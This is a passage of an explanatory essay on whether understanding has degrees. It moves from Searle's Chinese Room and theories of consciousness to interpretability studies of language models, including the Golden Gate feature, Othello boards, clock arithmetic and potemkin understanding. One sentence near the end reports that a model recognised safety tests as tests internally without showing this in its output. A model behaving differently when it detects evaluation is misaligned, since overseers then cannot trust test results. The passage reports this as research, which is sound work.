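*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) works out what follows if we can rank people by how well they understand, at least for one fact at a time. The paper extends epistemic logic, the formal study of statements about what people know, to statements about how well people understand why something is so.

In this logic, understanding has numbered levels, and each higher level requires an explanation that meets a more demanding standard. Anyone who meets one standard also meets all the lower ones. Level 1 is minimal understanding. Level 2 is meant to be ordinary understanding, which in Wei's view includes some grasp of why the explanation works. Scientists reach higher levels, and ideal understanding means meeting every standard. To understand a fact at a given level, a person must know the fact and have an explanation that meets that level's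 standard. The same explanation must also hold in every situation she can't rule out.

Wei's example is why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round might be at level 1, a physics student at level 2 and a researcher at level 5. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun but can't explain it is at 0. One person has a better understanding of why it does than another if her level is higher and the other person at least knows that it does. So the researcher understands it best, followed by the student, the child and then the bystander. Someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth isn't included in the comparison, because he doesn't know the fact being explained.

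The rules we would expect follow from this. No one understands something better than she herself does. If a researcher understands something better than a student, and the student understands it better than a child, then the researcher understands it better than the child. Vagueness also lowers the grade. Suppose someone has two explanations of a forest fire, lightning and arson, both of grade 2, but can't tell which is correct. She can still say "lightning or arson", but Wei gives this combined explanation a lower grade than either, so at most grade 1.

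Because the levels are whole numbers, with the ideal above them all, for any two people who know a fact, either they tie or one ranks above the other. The engineer and the teacher could therefore never disagree about how to rank two programs. Wei calls the levels an idealisation and lets whoever applies the logic decide what makes one standard more demanding than another. The criterion might be how specific an explanation is, or how well it would hold if circumstances changed. So we can't use the logic to find out whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands more, because we would have to settle that before assigning the levels.

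### Knowing what the words mean

An obvious objection to using these theories against Searle is that they are mostly about understanding why something happens or how a subject fits together, while he asked whether the man knows what the Chinese words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats knowing how to use words and what they mean as a separate kind of understanding, called linguistic understanding. The people in the examples already have it. The man with the litmus paper speaks all four languages, and the bystander knows what "orbits" means. Searle could therefore accept all these scales and say that they apply only to someone who already understands the words.

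Chen and colleagues include the meanings of words among the targets of understanding. Someone who knows only that a hamburger is a kind of food has a poorer grasp of the word than someone who knows that it contains meat, comes in a bun and can be burnt. Chen and colleagues also mention Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a person understands the word "bottle" when she can use it appropriately in different contexts, which people can do better or worse. Searle was asking about *stories* as well as words, and a reader who works out that the man didn't eat his hamburger has seen how the events are connected.

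But these scales don't remove Searle's worry, as EQUATION shows. The kinetic energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed. For a 9.8-kilogram object, this is the same calculation as the one for the distance something falls. If we enter 2, the program prints 19.6, which could be the number of metres something falls in two seconds or the energy in joules of a 9.8-kilogram object moving at two metres per second. The structure that gave EQUATION its high score fits both interpretations equally well, and so does every answer it could give about a new time or speed.

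The history of this program's formula could settle what its numbers are about. If people arrived at the formula by timing falling stones, we can say that its numbers are about falling. Searle would reply that those people knew what the numbers stood for, but that the program still doesn't.

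## Can understanding be graded if it requires consciousness?

When Searle tried to say what people have that a program like EQUATION lacks, he eventually turned to consciousness. If understanding requires consciousness, a machine without experiences does not understand to any degree, however well it connects facts.

Searle's 2010 restatement, that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", depends on what "the same program" means. Two machines run the same program if they go through the same formal steps, whatever they are made of, so what they share can't include the brain's causal powers. Here Searle is arguing about what programs leave out, and he doesn't explain why understanding should need consciousness.

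The original story doesn't show that understanding requires consciousness either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The man in the room is conscious but understands no Chinese, so his case shows only that someone can be conscious without understanding a language.

Searle based that further claim on a view about where meaning comes from. The word "hamburger" on a menu is about hamburgers only because people read it that way. The readers' thoughts can't get their meaning from another reader, because that reader's thoughts would need a reader too. So some states must have meaning of their own, and Searle held that these must be at least potentially conscious. On this view, a sleeping woman can still believe that Paris is in France, because the belief could become conscious. Chalmers concluded in 1996 that consciousness had become the real issue.

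Externalists agree that the series of readers has to stop, but they don't think it has to stop at a conscious mind. A photograph of Turing is about Turing because of how it was taken, even if someone mistakes him for another man. Dennett complained in 1987 that Searle had confused two claims, that meaning can't come from syntax and that *consciousness* of meaning can't. The man isn't aware of what the symbols mean, but that doesn't show that they mean nothing. Still, nobody thinks the photograph understands anything. Even if a state can be about something without consciousness, understanding requires more than that, and consciousness might be one of the requirements.

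### What the man has in English

The philosopher Terry Horgan argued in 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the real moral of the Chinese Room is that meaning of one's own requires inner states whose felt character already makes them about something. When the man in the room reads "hamburger", he has the experience of thinking of a hamburger, but when he reads the Chinese word for it, he has only the experience of seeing a squiggle.

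But the man's English differs from his Chinese in other ways too. In English he could pick out the hamburger on a tray of food, or say what would be odd about a customer who praised a burnt one. So the comparison can't show whether he understands English because of his experience or because of his abilities. Settling that requires cases in which someone has the abilities without the experience.

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, distinguishes grasping a fact from merely believing it. In his example, Jane has smoked for fifteen years and knows all about the dangers, but she quits only when a colleague gets lung cancer. She has learned nothing new about the risks, but she now grasps them. One theory is that grasping a thought means being able to draw the right inferences from it and act on them. Bourget prefers the theory that it means having a conscious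 experience with that thought as its content.

His best evidence concerns sizes and colours. He knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10<sup>18</sup> cubic kilometres, and he can infer that it is larger than his house and unsuitable as a tennis ball. Yet he doesn't think he really grasps how big it is. If the figure had been ten times larger, nothing going through his mind would be different. Similarly, someone who has never seen colours could learn to draw more inferences about red than most people can, and still not grasp what red is like.

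Bourget also argues that counting inferences gives absurd results. Every claim has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many. If grasping a claim meant being able to draw a large share of its consequences, everyone's grasp of everything would be zero. This objection is weaker than it seems, because we can judge people by the questions that matter for some purpose, as Kelp does with his pupil and his professor. The cases of size and colour are harder to answer, but in them we want to know what something looks like or to picture how big it is, so it isn't surprising that experience helps. It is less obvious that experience matters as much for seeing that a man didn't pay *because* his food was burnt.

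Harnad's link between understanding and consciousness is easier to attack because it rests on the feeling of understanding, which people can have when they are wrong. A student who has misread a proof may still feel that she understands it. Bourget's theory avoids this problem because it requires her to experience the proof's conclusion following from its premises, not just to feel that she understands.

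### Five and seven, or ten and fourteen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that counts against any such theory. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you say "12", but you had the experience of hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" Everything else in you worked as it should for 5 and 7.

If understanding is a matter of experience, you misunderstood the question even though you answered it correctly. You understood it, despite the odd experience, if understanding is a matter of what you can do. If the mismatch ran through your whole life, so that you also heard your own "12" as "24", neither you nor anyone else would ever have reason to correct you. Followers of Wittgenstein would say the experience is then irrelevant, since other people taught us language by responding to what we said and did, not to what we felt.

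Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can doubt that experience could be separated from thinking so neatly. The case of Daniel Tammet, who can produce thousands of digits of pi, may look a little like such a separation. He reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit, but unconscious processing may be producing both the digits and the colours. On the other hand, Bourget argues in later work that when people reason in words, consciousness is the medium in which the reasoning happens. If he is right, anyone who experienced the question as being about 10 and 14 would have answered "24". But that would be a fact about human minds, and it wouldn't show that a system built differently needs experience to understand a sum.

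Philosophers also discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. If understanding requires consciousness, a zombie understands nothing, yet no examination could tell it from a person who understands. Anyone who accepts this requirement therefore has to admit that good answers alone can never establish that somebody else understands English. Some critics go too far and infer that "real" understanding is no different from what the zombie does. The same reasoning would abolish the difference between someone in pain and a zombie that screams.

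A zombie would also be a good interpreter. It would translate the hamburger story correctly, spot a mistake in the other side's version and explain why the customer was angry. Someone who hired it would get everything she wanted from a person who understood both languages. That is a reason to think the zombie has something worth calling understanding.

### A lower edge with degrees above it

Suppose, though, that understanding requires consciousness, and that everything is either conscious or not. Conscious things could still understand to different degrees, depending on their skill, but an unconscious machine would understand nothing, however skilled it was.

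In 2015 Bourget doubted that conscious grasping comes in degrees, since he held that experiencing a given thought does not. On his view, when you picture the Sun and the Earth as a basketball and an apple seed, you fully grasp a vague thought, that the Sun is about *that* much bigger, rather than partly grasping that it has 1.3 million times the Earth's volume. The vaguer thought has some of the same effects on your reasoning. He allowed degrees only in the understanding you keep while asleep, since you may be more or less disposed to have the right experience when you need it.

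Bourget has since changed his mind. In *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, he argues that your grasp of a thought is more complete the more of its parts you experience, and the more closely your experience matches them. His example is Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads about the Sun's volume and then finds a scale drawing. She can't have the Sun or the Earth themselves in her experience, but she can experience two spheres, one roughly a million times bigger than the other, and build her thought around that. The experience must help make up the thought, not just occur at the same time. So understanding can depend on consciousness and still come in degrees.

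On this theory, people understand less than one might expect. Bourget doubts that human experience can include genuine iPhones, viruses or contracts, and suggests that it is limited to roughly the things our prehistoric ancestors often had to think about. A reader of the burnt hamburger story might experience the smell of the meat and some of the man's anger. But a restaurant bill is closer to a contract than to a smell, and she understands perfectly well that he owed money. Bourget can say that her grasp of this is incomplete but good enough for the purpose. If so, it seems to be good enough because she can draw the right conclusions about the bill, which an unconscious machine might also be able to do.

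### Could something be a borderline case of consciousness?

The edge is sharp only if there is always a fact about whether something is conscious. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline Consciousness* that there isn't always one. In a borderline case, it would be neither quite right nor quite wrong to say that there was any experience at all. Being half asleep doesn't count, because a confused stream of experience is still definitely experience.

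He argues by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp boundary between conscious and nonconscious systems, or the boundary is vague. He thinks anyone with a mainstream naturalistic view of consciousness should reject the first three options.

The sharp boundary is the hardest of these to rule out, because nature does contain abrupt changes, such as the freezing of water. But even freezing takes time, and the water is slush for a while. If consciousness depends on something as complicated as brain activity, it would be surprising if it had no intermediate stages. Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't extend to the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the world, not built out of anything else, because that view gives no such reason to expect intermediate stages.

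The main objection is that nobody can imagine a borderline case of consciousness. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a book by the philosopher Michael Tye, explains this by comparing consciousness to a light, which is definitely on even when it is dim. The review also notes that if everything is physical, there seems to be good reason to think that consciousness itself must be indeterminate. According to *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness has borderline cases.

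*An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) answers that the objection makes a paradoxical demand. To imagine what a borderline state is like, you have to imagine that it is like something, and then it is no longer borderline. You would fail at this whether or not borderline cases existed, so your failure isn't evidence against them. This is a good reply, although it doesn't supply an example of a borderline case. The image of the light also helps the objectors less than it seems to, because a cooling ember dims gradually and has no exact moment at which it stops glowing. If the objectors insist that consciousness isn't like an ember, they have to allow that it may not be like a lamp either.

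*Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* applies the idea to machines. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. The designer of an AI system could make information available to only some of these processes, and the system might then be neither determinately conscious nor determinately unconscious. This assumes that the theory is true of machines, and that sharing information widely is enough for experience. Searle would have denied that a program could become conscious this way.

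Even if some machines are borderline conscious, it doesn't follow that they understand a little. Suppose one of them can discuss any story as well as a person can. It may understand a great deal if it counts as conscious, but otherwise it understands nothing. Similarly, if a city taxes hot food, someone has to decide whether lukewarm soup is taxed in full or not at all. The same goes for a patient who is halfway through having his neurons replaced with chips and still talks as well as he ever did. Borderline consciousness would make it unclear whether Searle's verdict of zero understanding applies in these cases, but it wouldn't make them cases of slight understanding.

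### Two kinds of understanding

Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing a scale picture of the Sun and the Earth might give someone either more of the understanding she already had or "an entirely different kind", which unconscious beings can't have. On the second view, there are two kinds of understanding. *Working* understanding consists of connections and abilities, comes in degrees, and is possible for machines. *Felt* understanding consists of experiencing what one is thinking about, and an unconscious machine has none.

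*Why Mary left her room* defends a similar division. Its title refers to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. The paper treats knowing facts and grasping things through experience as separate aims, and holds that someone can achieve one without the other. Kim, who gives experience its own dimension, could accept this too.

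Separating working understanding from felt understanding resolves the awkward cases. The zombie interpreter has plenty of working understanding but no felt understanding. Mary gains felt understanding when she first sees a tomato, even though she may not be able to answer any new questions about optics. If you experience "10 and 14" but answer "12", you have a working understanding of the question you were asked and a felt understanding of a different one.

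This may just give each side its own word. We can check by avoiding the word "understand" and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Both might agree that a machine connects the burnt food with the unpaid bill, that it can say what the man would have done if the food had been good, and that it experiences nothing. If they disagreed only about whether to call this understanding, the dispute would be about vocabulary.

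But they would still disagree about whether anything in the machine is *about* hamburgers. Searle wouldn't accept working understanding as a lesser kind of understanding. He would compare it to the automatic door that "knows" when to open, because he thought a state that could never be conscious has no meaning of its own. The split view assumes he was wrong about this, so it can't be used to persuade him.

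They might also disagree about what consciousness does. Jane's new grasp of the dangers of smoking changed how she behaved, and Bourget thinks consciousness makes this possible in people. If nothing else could make it possible, unconscious machines should be bad at acting on what they know. If they turn out to be good at it, then something other than consciousness can make it possible, though consciousness may still do so in people.

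How much a machine would miss by having no experiences also depends on what it is trying to understand. It would miss nearly everything about the taste of burnt meat, but less about logic. In another of Bourget's examples, a philosophy student called Sue works out that a claim about a god and the number of stars must be true. She experiences only the claim's logical structure, not the god or the stars, and a machine could use that structure to reach the same answer. The hamburger story falls between these cases. A machine that has never tasted anything can still know that people dislike burnt food and that this is why the man walked out.

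## What do tests of present AI systems show about how much they understand?

The most sceptical answer is that language models understand nothing, because they only continue statistical patterns in text. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its best-known slogan in 2021, when they called such models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The simplest program that fits the description counts how often each short run of words occurs in a body of text. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does, the program is more likely to continue with "dog". On this view, a modern language model does much the same thing on a much larger scale, perhaps with some better rules of thumb. That would make it a practical version of Block's table of stored conversations.

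Searle's argument applies to any program, but the claim that a model has learned only word patterns is about particular programs, so experiments could show it to be false. If the claim is true, a model should do well only where the wording resembles its training text. Researchers who examine its internal states should find traces of word patterns, but nothing that stands for a bridge, a board position or a rule of arithmetic. Altering those states may make the model's answers worse, but it shouldn't change them in the orderly way we would expect if the states stood for something.

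Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that interpretability research has made the flat denial increasingly hard to defend. They start from the idea that to understand is to see connections, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions and appearances of the same thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things through facts, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, and keeps track of facts that change.
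- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that they all follow.

They examine which kind of mechanism does a particular job inside a particular model, rather than trying to place language models as a class on one of these tiers.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic searched for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models. They couldn't find them by examining the network's units one at a time, because a network seems to store more concepts than it has units. It spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

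The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activity of one layer of the model. It has far more units than the layer, but its training penalises it for using more than a few at once. Ideally, each unit stands for one thing, which researchers identify by checking which inputs make the unit most active.

One of these units, or "features", responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in descriptions in several languages, and in pictures. It reached its highest activity only for this bridge, so it wasn't simply a detector of bridges or famous landmarks.

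To test whether the feature affects the model's behaviour or only tracks the bridge, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the unaltered model about its physical form, it answered that it didn't have one. The altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its towers. It kept bringing the conversation back to the bridge, whatever the topic.

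This is difficult to explain if the model has only counted words. The phrases that set off the feature have few words in common, and some are in different languages, yet changing one internal quantity had an effect that made sense in terms of the bridge. But ten times the normal maximum is an extreme setting, so the result is better evidence that the feature can control what the model writes than of how the model uses it in an ordinary conversation. The method is also in dispute. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 paper that obtained interpretable features from networks whose parameters were still random, which suggests that some features come from the method rather than from anything the network has learned.

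Later work has found features that are even less tied to words. In 2025, researchers described a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes.

### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square, because discs can change colour several times during a game.

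In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict each move in a game of Othello from the moves before it. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its predictions were nearly always legal, even when the researchers had left about a quarter of the possible games out of its training.

They then trained "probes", separate small networks, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a powerful enough probe might be computing the position on its own. Nanda and colleagues addressed this later in 2023 with a much simpler probe that could only add up the internal activity with fixed weights. It recovered the board almost perfectly, as long as they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", according to whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white".

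Both teams also changed the model's record of a disc on its internal board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. Li compared the model to a crow that listens to a game through a window and calls out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch laid out in the current position and rearranges a few, and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal boards in larger and more recent language models.

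*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) complicates this result. The researchers trained five kinds of network on Othello games, then gave them many small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the position. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two sequences of moves lead to the same position, and should usually distinguish different positions. All five kinds did poorly. They tended to treat positions with the same legal moves as alike. When the researchers gave a network extra training to reproduce the board, it often got some discs wrong but the legal moves exactly right.

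So the networks seem to have learned as much about the board as they needed to choose legal moves. Some of what they learned also carried over to another task, in which a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, had to identify which colour had more discs. It was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 75% if it hadn't.

### Addition on a clock

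The third experiment, also by Nanda and colleagues in 2023, used a very small transformer that learned only to add the numbers 0 to 112. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. The researchers trained the transformer on some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

The model at first memorised the training sums, soon getting almost all of them right while doing badly on sums it had never seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking". In this experiment, grokking happened only when training also penalised large parameters, which favours a compact method over a long list of answers.

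The researchers worked out the network's method by examining its parameters. The network turns each number into an angle, as if 113 hours were marked on a clock face. It adds the angles of 55 and 71 using standard trigonometric formulas, and the result goes once round the clock and stops at 13. It then scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of 360° × (55 + 71 − *c*) ÷ 113, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

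The network needs more than one clock because the cosine hardly changes near its peak. The wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. So the network uses five clocks that turn at different speeds and adds up their scores. On a clock that turns 40 times as fast, for example, 12 scores only −0.61. The wrong answer 30 scores 0.99 on that clock, but only 0.59 on the slow one. Adding the scores from just these two clocks gives 2 for 13, 1.58 for 30 and 0.39 for 12.

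The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They measured how well the memorised answers did with the clock mechanism disabled, and how well the clocks did with everything else disabled. The clocks had been developing gradually before the test score jumped. The jump came as the pressure towards small parameters removed the memorised sums.

The flat denial can't account for this network, which had dropped its stored answers and could do sums it had never seen. But like the man in the Summation Room who learns addition as a routine for squiggles, it can't apply its method to apples. It also needed thousands of passes to find the rule, and its method stayed fixed once training ended. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallised" understanding and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new rule on the spot. They thought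 the models of the time were weak at this, and cited ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Later models did much better on the original version, so that judgement is out of date, and harder versions have followed.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to use it

Teachers can test whether a student understands a concept with only a few questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will make that mistake both when defining haiku and when writing them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests are valid for machines only if machines misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model might pass a test that a person could pass only by understanding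 the concept, and still not understand it. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly:

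- When a model had to say whether something was an example of the concept, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55. On this scale 1 is as bad as guessing, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.
- When a model had to produce an example of its own, it failed 40% of the time.
- When it had to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept, it also failed 40% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent. The model produced an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem step by step before answering, was inconsistent in fewer than 2%.

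In Baumberger's terms, many of these models were closer to a minimal grasp of the concepts than to a good one, since they could restate them far more reliably than they could apply them. It is less clear that their mistakes are inhuman, because the researchers didn't measure how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks. Plenty of people can define the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it, and still fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. The researchers also give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make, such as the failed rhymes, and these are better evidence of inhuman mistakes than the average error rates.

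All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and it is not known whether models from 2026 would do better. The original results offer only limited and mixed evidence. DeepSeek-R1, another model that reasons step by step, did somewhat better than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at recognising examples (0.47 against 0.57, where lower is better), no better at producing them, and worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36).

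### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and could predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by discovering that the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity.

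Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of positions in new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further on some of the true forces and had it predict the rest. It did poorly, although a network that already relied on something like Newton's law should do well on this task. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit the predicted forces, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, regardless of distance. The same search gave Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

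They also ran a small test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that these were forces, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. Such models are trained on a good deal of text about gravity, so they probably had the law but did not recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and all three models are now old.

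Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the orbit network's failure to how its input represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network started with no information about which intervals were close together. It learned a rough map from its data, but it couldn't work out forces without accurate distances.

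Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the network would learn to handle its own mistakes. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while with only two, the reverse was true.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds. If a planet was at position *p* a moment ago and is now at *q*, its next position is roughly 2*q* − *p* plus a term for its acceleration. Any network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore compute the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass amounts to computing the force. Liu and colleagues restricted the network to two positions because they already knew that two were enough under Newton's law. They also looked for forces inside the network, whereas Vafa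 and colleagues set a harder test by requiring a network to use forces in a new task.

The network that fitted ellipses also made the better long-range predictions. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the system with the higher score did not have the deeper model. Ordinary training rewards prediction, so it is unsurprising that it led to Kepler's answer. Kepler did understand something about the planets, though.

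### A committee of methods

A language model can define a sonnet correctly and then fail to recognise one. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that this could be because a model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can develop, so it may have several for the same job, some general and some simple shortcuts, all working at once.

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated the total at around 92. Others computed its last digit, 5, or its last two digits, 95, and together the mechanisms produced 95. The model neither recalled a memorised answer nor used the method taught in school. It completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by two routes, one that made any sport a more likely answer and one that led from Jordan to basketball.

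In that case the routes agreed, but they can also conflict. Researchers found a mechanism that responds to logical form and correctly handles arguments such as "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits". If the premises are absurd, for instance that all vegetations are institutions, other mechanisms that respond to plausibility can override it, and the model is less likely to accept an equally valid argument. The Othello model had shortcuts alongside its internal board, such as a tendency to favour edge squares late in the game.

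In 2025, Merullo and colleagues found a way to separate the two kinds of mechanism. They identified parameters that matter for many different inputs and others that matter for only a few. When they removed those that matter for only a few, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given.

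This makes a model's good answers weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. We can't tell from a correct sum whether a general method or a collection of shortcuts produced it, and when a model has both, the general method doesn't always determine the answer. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but think people are much better at overriding them and looking for a single principle.

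### Reports from the inside

Asking a model which method it used helps only if its answer depends on what happened inside it, which is Kim's self-modelling dimension. Even then, the answer can still be false. In the Golden Gate experiment, the altered feature caused the model to describe itself as a bridge, when an accurate report would have been that something was pushing its answers towards the bridge.

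In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the most detailed study of this question so far, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words. Their tool, the "Jacobian lens", measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the model's chance of producing a particular word, next or later. It averages this effect over a thousand texts to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than its effect in a single context.

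When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote only the count. As it counted, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness".

They call the collection of these states the J-space. It contains only a small part of the network's activity, but the model uses it for more than preparing words. According to Anthropic, once the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning. So the model also reasons with at least some of the states it can report.

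A training experiment supports this connection. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it. When they removed the new states from the J-space, most of the improvement disappeared.

The findings also change Beckmann and Queloz's picture of a committee whose members mostly work alone, since many parts of the network seem to write to the J-space and read from it. This resembles the sharing of information in global workspace theory, but Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the theory's whole architecture. In the brain, signals loop back to the areas they came from, while the sharing observed in the model happens in a single pass through the network. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

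There are also limits to what this shows about self-reports. The lens can read only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers call it approximate and incomplete. They selected these states because they dispose the model to say certain words, so the discovery is that the states also have other functions, not that the model can say the words. Being disposed to say "done" is also not the same as reporting truthfully that one has been thinking about being done. Nor does a model's not mentioning a state show that the state is absent. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test, even when this didn't appear in its output.

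Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside scrutiny is desirable. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, and their questions led to some of the changes. Their criticism was useful, but they did not independently repeat the experiments.

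### An uneven profile

Taken as results about one kind of system, networks that learn by predicting what comes next, these experiments suggest a profile like this:

| Respect | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a thing under many descriptions | Strong | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Tracking a changing situation | Strong in a closed game, less certain elsewhere | Small Othello models |
| Finding a general rule in training | Possible, but often mixed with shortcuts | A tiny addition network, Claude 3.5 |
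| Applying a concept after defining it | Uneven | Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 |
| Using a deeper law in a new task | Weak | An orbit network, three models from 2025 |
| Reporting internal states | Partial | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Experience | Unknown | None of these tests |

No single model produced all these results, and some of the best evidence comes from networks that could do only one task. The profile therefore shows what such systems can be like, and a particular model from 2026 may do better or worse in any row. Still, if the flat denial were right, the systems should have been weak in every row that the experiments could test, and in several they were not.

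### What would a follower of Searle say?

Searle would say that these interventions are just more syntax. The man in the room, with his 20,000 volumes of parameters, could find the numbers for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, multiply them by ten and continue his arithmetic. He would then produce the Chinese for "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" without knowing that he had mentioned a bridge. He could also change the record of an Othello disc without knowing that there was a game. The interventions show that the program's states affect its later states in an orderly way, which Searle never denied.

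A follower of Searle can't use these systems' failures as evidence that they don't understand, because Searle meant his conclusion to hold even for a machine that answers perfectly. Anyone who treats bad rhymes and nonsensical laws of gravity as support for him would also have to accept good rhymes and Newton's law as evidence against him.

Searle described the Chinese subsystem inside the man as knowing only which squiggle follows which. That may be true of the man, but the experiments show that it is a poor description of the Othello model, whose next move depends on a record of the whole board, including discs that have changed colour since they last appeared in the input. A follower of Searle can give up this description and still hold that the record means nothing to the system, but must then explain what else the system would need, and "more than word patterns" is no longer an adequate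 answer.

Searle's answer would probably be consciousness, or the causal powers of the brain. Evidence that the chips had such powers could change his mind, but none of these experiments tested the chips. Each would give the same result on any machine that ran the same program, or if the man in the room did all the calculations by hand.

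## What changes in judging AI systems if understanding has degrees?

If understanding comes in degrees and in several respects, "this assistant understands contracts" isn't yet a claim that anyone can check. Chen and colleagues offer a five-step guide for turning such statements into checkable ones:

1. Specify the system.
2. Specify the target, which is whatever the system may or may not understand.
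3. Choose a sense of understanding. It may depend on the system's internal model, its abilities or both, and it may also require a certain history or certain experiences.
4. Check whether the evidence fits that sense of understanding and reaches as far as the claim. If it doesn't, narrow the system or the target.
5. State whether the system understands the target.

### Does this assistant understand contracts?

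Suppose a law firm is considering buying an assistant made up of a language model with access to the firm's files. The seller says the assistant understands contracts. As evidence, the seller reports that the model passed the American bar exam and that the assistant found the termination clause in 96 out of 100 commercial leases.

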